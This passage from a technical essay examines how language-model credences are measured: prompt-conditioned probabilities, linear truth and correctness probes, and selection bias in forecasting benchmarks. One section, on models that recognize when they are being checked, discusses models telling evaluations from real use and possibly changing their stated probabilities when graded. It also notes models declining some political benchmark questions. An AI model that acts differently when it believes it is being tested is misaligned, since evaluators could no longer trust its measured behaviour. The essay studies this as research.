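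The definition includes the question, so it gives a credence conditional on somebody having asked. If the water main system treats an engineer's question as evidence, its assent and dissent will give 17%, the same as its written answer. Hofweber and colleagues would not call this Bayesian updating, because they doubt that current language models, which have no perception, can have evidence in the required sense. The result is still 17%, however, and the definition gives no credence for a main that nobody has asked about.

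The inferred credence also depends on whether the question asks about a claim or its negation. Qwen3.8-27B is biased toward "no", so a researcher would infer an average credence of 0.11 in entailment by asking whether that label applies, and 0.58 by asking whether it does not. The definition allows a model's credences in a claim and its negation to add up to something other than 1, which Hofweber and colleagues would count as a failure of rationality.

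Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, deals with wording by adding together the probabilities of replies with similar meanings. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording, the figures are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total is still 0.60. Dixon then fits a formula that converts such totals into probabilities of the patient's condition, using cases where a reference model supplies the correct probability. In Dixon's experiments, the results stayed largely stable under paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence.

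A water utility could fit a formula of this kind to return 2% when the model's replies imply 17%. The correction would come from the reference probabilities, not from anything the model believes. Dixon does not claim to have access to a model's "true belief".

### The same answers after different prompts

A prompt can change an answer's token probability even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang found this in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions. This gave 20 combinations of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, then measured the guess's token score after different prompts. The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the guess's tokens, so longer answers don't automatically score lower.

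For the *Fight Club* question, this would mean reading the probability of "David Fincher" after the bare question and again after the prompt that asked for a guess and a probability. The average score probably rose so much, from 0.149 to 0.732, partly because a model can also answer a bare question with a sentence such as "The film was directed by David Fincher", which leaves less probability for the name alone. Neither prompt contains evidence about who directed the film, so the rise can't be a rational update.

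Switching from the bare question to the original prompt reversed which measure of confidence was better calibrated, the stated probability or the token score, in 8 of the 20 combinations. With the bare question, the calibration errors of the two measures differed by 0.304 on average, and the switch changed that difference by an average of 0.287.

The token score's own average calibration error was nearly the same after the bare question and the original prompt (0.309 and 0.308), but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. The average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

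The prompt also changed the order of the scores, so rescaling them would not solve the problem. Kim and Kang measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The scores' AUROC rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for the stated probabilities. Kim and Kang also found the shift in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that "no context is a neutral token baseline".

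Most of the shift came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Once a prompt included that instruction, switching to the full original prompt moved the calibration gap by only 0.113. The shift was also much smaller when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, at 0.057 or less for four of the five models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly found in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) that removing the request for a confidence rating barely changed the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

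Restricting the possible answers therefore makes token probabilities less sensitive to instructions, which favors measures based on "yes" and "no". It does not remove the effect of evidence in the question, because every version of the prompt still includes the question.

A model's own answers also become part of its context. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to keep answering the same multiple-choice question. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Repeating a guess provides no new evidence, so a coherent model's probabilities would on average stay where they started. The settled numbers may be more repeatable than the first ones, but the researchers got them by adding text to a context that still contained the question.

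### Probes for truth and correctness

A linear probe multiplies each activation at one point in the text by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, so that the total separates the two groups. They can then apply the same weights to new text.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such a reading depends on earlier sentences. In one example, the model reads that a picture shows four children playing in some water, followed by the claim that the children are wet. The first sentence should raise the probe's reading for the second, and the probes did generally respond to such premises. But they often also responded when the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters. Changing the premise's activations along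 the direction the probe measures also affected the reading for the later claim, so the models seem to use that direction when they draw conclusions.

These experiments used Llama 2 and OLMo, which are now old models, but the method requires a statement as input with newer models too. To estimate whether a water main is leaking, a researcher would have to enter something like "This main is leaking". A model might treat that as testimony, and so as stronger evidence of a leak than an engineer's question.

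Other probes predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations at the last token of a question, before the model wrote anything. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for the rest. A probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did, but it failed on grade-school math problems.

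Later work extended this to programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a task would pass, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from the prompt's length. Long reasoning makes prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, and 0.76 for a more flexible probe.

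All these probes read the network before the answer but after the question. If the water main system's answer is "no leak" and its unconditional credence in a leak is 2%, a perfect correctness probe would give the answer a 98% chance of being right. But if the engineer's question has raised the credence to 17%, the probe would give it an 83% chance.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A probe can even use evidence that doesn't affect the model's own estimate. For example, if engineers mostly write "again" when a main really is leaking, a probe trained on their messages could learn to respond to traces of that word in the activations, even if the word doesn't change the model's estimate.

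Probes that read a model's internals may rely partly on information already in the prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. For factual questions, the probes usually became useful within the first few layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, the probe at that early point did no better than a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt.

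Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues have better evidence of a signal inside the model. On questions about cities, their probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.18 higher than the best alternative's. The alternatives included classifiers trained on a separate model's representation of the question. The wording of the questions alone would not easily explain that advantage on a new subject.

The labels also determine the scale of the probe's output. If the activations contain no information about which mains leak, a well-fitted probe that outputs probabilities will return the share of leaking mains in its training data. For the same model, that output will be 17% if researchers train the probe on the 354 mains that engineers asked about, 2% if they train it on all 10,000, and 50% if they train it on equal numbers of leaking and sound mains.

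Researchers often train truth probes on balanced sets like the last one. They can correct the output for the true rate of leaks, but the 2% then comes from the utility's records and is not evidence of the model's credence. A probe calibrated on one task can also be miscalibrated on another. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on trivia still ranked answers to math problems usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

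### Whether probe readings change less than answers

Even if a probe's scale is arbitrary, its readings might change less with context than stated answers do. The best evidence comes from role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin. When its instructions described the character, Llama 3.3 70B always answered questions about its identity in character. Yet the truth probe's readings changed little, even for false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether.

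Training the model on in-character answers raised the readings for such claims by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. By comparison, training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the readings for falsehoods about historical evil by 0.28. However, for all 15 characters, instructions to play the role lowered the readings less for false claims the character would have accepted than for those it would have rejected.

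Conversations can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation about AI consciousness as if the model had taken part in it. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

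The effect was much weaker when the model read a science fiction story presented as fiction. This may help explain why the role-play results differed, since instructions to play Darwin make the pretense obvious, but the two experiments also used different models and probes. The pattern is discouraging for the engineer's question. The readings held steady for facts unrelated to the conversation, but her conversation is about the main she wants a probability for.

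*Not One Belief* compares several measures in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, and the user then either asked it to answer again or said it was wrong and suggested a different, incorrect answer. One measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when the prompt asks whether its current answer is true. The table gives the average change in each measure after the user's second message.

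| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token score | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

Asking a trivia question again provides little or no evidence about the answer, so a good measure should hardly change. P(True) hardly changed, but the probe changed more than stated confidence did. When the user suggested a wrong answer, P(True) fell, as it should, mostly in cases where the model adopted that answer. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while P(True)'s rose from 0.852 to 0.862. Asking the model directly therefore worked better than reading its activations. This comparison covers one small model, and the probe's tendency to rise when the model repeated a wrong answer held up on new questions for only two of six models.

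Stability also varies from belief to belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a claim the model appears to believe and x is another claim it does not reject. They defined the stability of P as the share of claims x for which the probe's reading for P stays above a threshold. For a typical model among the 12 they tested, stability averaged 0.88 for claims about the locations of cities and 0.71 for claims about the uses of medicines.

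Most facts about one city have no bearing on where another city is, so many of the failures for cities are probably responses to irrelevant text. The measure could still help identify fragile beliefs. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable of two equally probable beliefs changed more on average when a user challenged it, although many of the differences were small and uncertain.

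### Reading the network before the question arrives

Most language models process text in one direction, so the activations at a word depend only on that word and the words before it. If a prompt gives a main's records first and the engineer's question last, the activations over the records are the same whatever she asks, so her question can't affect a probe that reads them there.

However, the network may not have estimated the chance of a leak at that point, because nothing in the text has required an estimate. The probe might then be computing its own estimate from the records. The choice to load this main's records can also be evidence about whether there is a leak, unless the utility loads them on a schedule.

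The sealed boxes from the direct test could show whether such a reading is a credence the model uses. Researchers would train the probe on other problems with known probabilities, then leave it unchanged. They would write a prompt that describes 100 boxes, 20 of which contain a coin, before explaining how the asker chose one. The probe should give 20% just after the description of the boxes, and 40% if the researchers change the number of boxes with a coin to 40. The second result would rule out a probe that always gives 20%. Rewording the description should not change the reading.

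Researchers could also read the probe after the question, when the asker has looked inside the boxes and L is 3. The model should then answer 43%. If the probe also reads 43%, it is measuring the credence given the question. If it still reads 20%, it may have found an unconditional credence that the network keeps even though its answer uses the evidence.

A stronger test would change the activations, as Schouten and colleagues did with their premises. Researchers could leave the text at 20 coins but alter the activations over the description until the probe reads 40%. If the model starts from this number and updates on the question, its answer should rise from 43% to 67%, because odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1 when L is 3. An answer that stayed at 43% would be harder to interpret, since the network could have recomputed the original 20% from the rest of the text.

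## What a calibration check shows when questions are selected

Researchers usually judge a model's probabilities by their calibration, whether they take them from its text or from its activations. But they can check calibration only on questions that somebody asked. If people ask more often about events that are going to happen, an oracle that reports P(E|Q), the probability of the event given that the question was asked, passes the check, while one that reports its unconditional credence, P(E), looks miscalibrated.

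Suppose a supermarket chain expects 1,000 deliveries next week, of which 100 will be late. Store managers sometimes hear about a breakdown or a closed road, so they ask about 40 of the 100 late deliveries and 90 of the 900 others. L is 0.4 divided by 0.1, or 4. Of the 130 deliveries they ask about, 30.8% are late. Two oracles have no other information about individual deliveries, so one always answers 30.8% and the other always answers 10%.

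The Brier score, or average squared error, shows what the wrong answer costs. If a forecaster gives the same answer r to every question and a share b of the events happen,

Brier score = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

Here b(1 − b) is the score of the best constant answer, and (r − b)² is the penalty for missing it.

| | 130 deliveries that managers ask about | All 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 30.8% | 0.213 (calibrated) | 0.133 |
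| Always answers 10% | 0.256 | 0.090 (calibrated) |

Answering 30.8% for every delivery on the full list adds about 0.043 to the Brier score. Answering 10% adds the same amount on the managers' questions, where it does slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. A developer who saw only the result on the managers' questions might retrain the second oracle to say 30.8%. If the chain then used the oracle's answers to plan for all 1,000 deliveries, it would prepare for 308 late ones instead of 100.

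The first oracle also has a worse Brier score on the questions where it is calibrated than on the full list, where it is far from calibrated (0.213 against 0.133; lower is better). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions in which different shares of the events happen.

### When calibration carries over

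Take all the cases to which an oracle gives the answer r, and let S be the event that a case gets into the check. Bayes' rule gives

odds of E in the check = L(r) × odds of E among all these cases, where L(r) = P(S|E, r) / P(S|not E, r)

The answer is calibrated on the check if the odds there are r to 1 − r. Now suppose someone uses the same answer for questions chosen in another way, with a ratio of L′(r). Then

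odds of E in the new use = (L′(r) / L(r)) × r / (1 − r)

For an answer between 0 and 1, calibration carries over only if the two ratios are equal. The full list of deliveries has a ratio of 1, so the odds of 4 to 9 become 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If managers in another region ask only after a driver phones them, their ratio might be 10, and 53% of the deliveries that get an answer of 30.8% would then be late. Someone who knows both ratios can correct the answers with this formula.

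The ratio compares cases that get the same answer, so calibration can hold even if events are more or less common among the cases people ask about than overall. Suppose 200 of the deliveries have long routes and 80 of those are late, while only 20 of the other 800 are. An oracle that knows the routes answers 40% for long routes and 2.5% for the rest. If managers ask about all the long routes and no others, 40% of the deliveries they ask about are late, compared with 10% overall. The 40% answer is still correct for the long routes, because within that group the managers' choice is unrelated to lateness. The check doesn't test the 2.5% answer, because nobody asked about a short route.

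The derivation also assumes that the oracle gives the same answer in the new setting. An oracle that accounts for how people choose their questions could give 30.8% when a manager asks and 10% in a scheduled review of every delivery, and be calibrated in both settings. A check that uses only managers' questions can't distinguish it from an oracle that always gives 30.8%.

### How benchmarks choose their questions

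*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that ForecastBench adds 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A fixed rule generates the other half from datasets, for example by asking whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now, so nobody picks a share because of a rumor. The choice of datasets still affects the mix of questions. In one list of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half concern a single database of armed conflicts.

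Other test sets use narrower rules. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes one that takes 30 questions a day from events on the prediction market Polymarket that should resolve the next day. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes another that keeps markets on politics, economics and AI but drops sports and weather.

The share of questions that resolve "yes" varies widely between sets. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) gives the share for a sample of ForecastBench's market questions. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) counts outcomes on Manifold, where users write their own questions and bet play money. For *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Wang, Wang and Deng collected questions from Polymarket and had AI agents write new ones for the FABench benchmark.

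| Questions | Who posed them | Resolved yes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ForecastBench market questions, 2024–2025 | Four forecasting platforms | 15% |
| 300 Polymarket questions, March 2026 | Polymarket | 22% |
| 6,272 Manifold markets on outside events | Manifold users | 42% |
| 6,150 Manifold markets of the form "Will I...?" | The person concerned | 45% |
| 287 FABench questions, July 2026 | Mostly AI agents | 62% |
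| 232 FABench questions, March 2026 | AI agents | 63% |

A forecaster that always answered 15% would be calibrated on the first set and 48 percentage points too low on the last. We can't determine L for any of the sets from these shares, because nobody has a list of the questions that weren't asked. As with the long routes, the shares also don't prove that a well-informed forecaster's calibration would fail to carry over.

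Some of the variation probably comes from the questions' topics. FABench's technology questions often ask whether an announced event, such as a product launch, will happen as planned, and 78% of them resolved yes. Its questions about economic statistics ask whether a figure will exceed the last published one, and 49% of the economy questions resolved yes.

The question format also affects how often markets resolve no. Polymarket often splits one event into several yes-or-no markets, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) counts 614,883 traded markets from 255,427 events. If ten candidates run for one office and each has a market, nine of the ten resolve no.

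Such sets can also make a good forecaster look badly calibrated. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the favorites wins, a rate of 20% among the five, so this forecaster seems to be off by 10 points, although the forecast is much more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 versus 0.0099). All 100 questions depend on a single vote, so they provide far less evidence about calibration than 100 separate events would. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their March set of Polymarket questions by taking at most one question per event.

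### Questions that give away their answers

Researchers often test forecasters on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. Paleka and colleagues show how this can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model tested on this question in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes by then. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 resolved by 2024, the answer must be yes. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions could only have resolved early, so they needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial to anyone who knew when they had resolved.

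FABench's July set seems to allow the same inference. Its questions have deadlines up to 184 days after July 1, 2026, but it includes only those that had resolved by mid-September. A question about whether something will happen by December could be included only if it was settled early, usually because the event had happened.

Questions written from news articles have another bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are similarly overspecific, although they acknowledge this is a subjective judgment.

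In their earlier work on consistency checks, Paleka and colleagues expected most questions generated from articles to resolve yes, so they had a model change names and other details to create similar questions with different answers. They now call this an incomplete fix. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) also generates questions from articles, and Wang and colleagues note that over 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer before they were edited.

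Paleka and colleagues measured how much a question's text reveals about its outcome by training a small language model from 2021 to predict outcomes from the text alone. They balanced the yes-or-no data so that guessing would be right half the time. The model was right more than 80% of the time on news questions from the dataset with the Detroit example, 59% on Manifold and 55% on Metaculus. If the model is wrong equally often on questions that resolve "yes" and questions that resolve "no", its prediction of "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at least 80/20, or 4, on the news questions, about 1.4 on Manifold and about 1.2 on Metaculus.

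Not all of this is leakage, since a tenfold increase in a country's attacks is unlikely whoever asks about it. But hindsight can't shape the wording of questions about next month's news, so a model that learned to use such clues will do worse in practice than on the test.

Hindsight doesn't always change the share of questions that resolve yes. For five of FABench's nine subjects, including sports and weather, AI agents wrote questions after the forecast date while searching the open web, so they could see some outcomes. For the other four, they used only sources from before that date. In both groups, 62% of the questions resolved yes, though the first group included some health questions that agents wrote using only the earlier sources.

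A test set can also favor questions where the evidence pointed to the actual outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark called Hindcast that keeps only Polymarket markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly support the side that later won. Suppose a forecaster reads such posts and gives the side they support a 70% chance, which is right for markets in general. In Hindcast that side always wins, so the forecaster looks far too cautious. A developer who corrected for this would make it overconfident on markets in general.

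### Market prices are about posed questions too

Researchers often compare models with prediction markets, whose prices also cover only questions that somebody posed. *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* suggests that bettors should update on the fact that a question was posed. Suppose a store manager opens a market on whether a delivery will be late. Of the deliveries that prompt such a market, 30.8% are late, so a trader who ignores the manager's reasons for asking and sells tickets that pay $1 on a late delivery for 10 cents each loses about 21 cents per ticket on average. Competition should push the price to about 31 cents. Traders don't need to work out L for this to happen if they remember how often similar markets resolved yes.

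Prices on Manifold are consistent with this. Users can choose a market's opening price, but at least 90% of the markets that Chen and colleagues studied opened at the default of 50%. For outside events, traders moved prices down to a final average of 42.8%, close to the 41.9% of those markets that resolved yes. These prices are well calibrated for events that users chose to ask about, but that doesn't make 42% a sensible starting point for an event that nobody has posted.

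Traders did worse when people asked about themselves, for example whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price in these markets was 49.4%, but only 45.0% resolved yes. The gap appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person asking never traded. There was no gap when the question was about something the person wouldn't want, such as falling ill. Traders may give too much weight to the intention that a posted goal suggests. Chen and colleagues also consider that traders may be forecasting what they hope will happen.

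Adjusting the prices with a correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that prices didn't separate people who would succeed from people who would fail. Similarly, correcting for selection can fix the average level of an oracle's answers, but it can't add information about individual cases.

### When a model recognizes the check

The formula for carrying calibration over assumes that a model answers the same way in a check and in ordinary use. But a check is part of the query context, and a model can often recognize it. FABench's prompt tells the model to forecast "as someone standing at the information as-of date" and specifies the exact answer format. OpenAI's models also saw the test date, which the surrounding software added, so they could infer that the forecast date had passed. Telling a model to forecast from an earlier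 date may not help, since Li and colleagues found in their work on simulated ignorance that such an instruction closed only about half the gap.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They showed each model transcripts of both and asked which each one was. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Asking about evaluations may make a model suspect one, but AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so it would not change if suspicion rose equally for all of them. They did not study whether models act on what they recognize.

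Recognizing a benchmark can be a legitimate reason to change a forecast. Suppose a model's evidence about an event justifies a 40% probability in a benchmark where half the questions resolve yes. If the evidence is equally informative in other benchmarks, the right forecast would be about 11% where 15% of questions resolve yes and 52% where 62% do. A model that recognized these last two benchmarks and knew their rates could be calibrated on both. But a user who asks about the same event hasn't drawn the question from either benchmark, so neither forecast would be right for that user.

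A model might also become more careful or more assertive when it thinks someone is grading it. No 2026 study appears to have measured whether models state different probabilities when they think they are being tested. The closest evidence is *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), which gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in prompts that resembled either an exam or ordinary work. The exam-style prompts made the model's reasoning longer but did not reliably improve its accuracy. In a separate comparison, praising caution led to fewer confident errors than praising competence. The researchers tested only one small model, and they counted hedges and confident errors rather than asking for probabilities.

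Research on other behavior suggests the effect could be small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites findings that models respond less to signs of a capability test than to signs of a safety test, and that saying they are being tested has a limited effect on what they do. A calibration check is closer to a capability test. But stated confidence is easy to shift. Zhang and colleagues found that a short remark before the question raised it, whether approving, critical or irrelevant.

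An experimenter could test this by giving separate copies of a model the same forecasting question, once in a benchmark's format and once as an ordinary request. The experimenter should state in both versions how they chose the event, so that the format carries no extra evidence about it. If the stated probabilities differ more between formats than between repeated answers to the same prompt, the format is affecting them. To check whether this happens because the model recognizes a test, the experimenter could ask fresh copies which prompts look like tests, then see whether the probabilities differ most for the prompts that are easiest to recognize.

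### What a check should report

A calibration result is hard to apply without knowing where the questions came from and the rule used to select them. Relevant details include who wrote the questions, whether the writers could see outcomes, the deadline for resolving them, and the share that resolved yes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly recommends that studies describe their design and list the ways outcomes could still leak.

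A description of the selected questions should also include their difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. When a test mixes the two kinds of task, these errors can offset each other, so a model can look calibrated on average when it is miscalibrated on both.

The rule should also cover questions that a model doesn't answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of FABench's questions, mostly political ones, and Wang and colleagues scored each model only on the questions it answered. For market questions, *ForecastBench* (2024) fills in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast, so if a model skips the questions that are hard for it, its score partly reflects the crowd's calibration.

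The report should include the exact prompt, including anything the surrounding software adds, because Kim and Kang showed that measured calibration can change with the text before an answer. The scale also matters, since *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models use only a few of the numbers on the usual 0–100 scale, and recommends a 0–20 scale instead.

Finally, a check needs a comparison set drawn at random from a list compiled without regard to the outcomes. For the supermarket, this could be 100 of the 1,000 deliveries. About 10 of them would be late, while an oracle that gave 30.8% each time would predict about 31, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Smaller effects need larger samples. If L were 1.2, the oracle would give 11.8% instead of 10%, and detecting the difference reliably would take more than 2,000 deliveries.

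As with the nightly checks of the water mains, the prompts for the comparison set should include how the cases were chosen. Otherwise, an oracle that reasons correctly will fail because the prompt is misleading. An oracle that is calibrated on both the managers' questions and the random ones can account for how people choose what to ask. If it passes only on the managers' questions, the chain can use its answers to them but shouldn't apply those probabilities to the full list.

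Random sampling is straightforward when a complete list exists, as it does for deliveries, water mains or companies' quarterly results. But no such list exists of the wars, mergers and resignations that might happen next year. Researchers can list part of that range, such as all pairs of neighboring countries, and ask the same question about a random sample of them. For events outside any such list, a check can establish calibration only for the kinds of questions people chose to ask.
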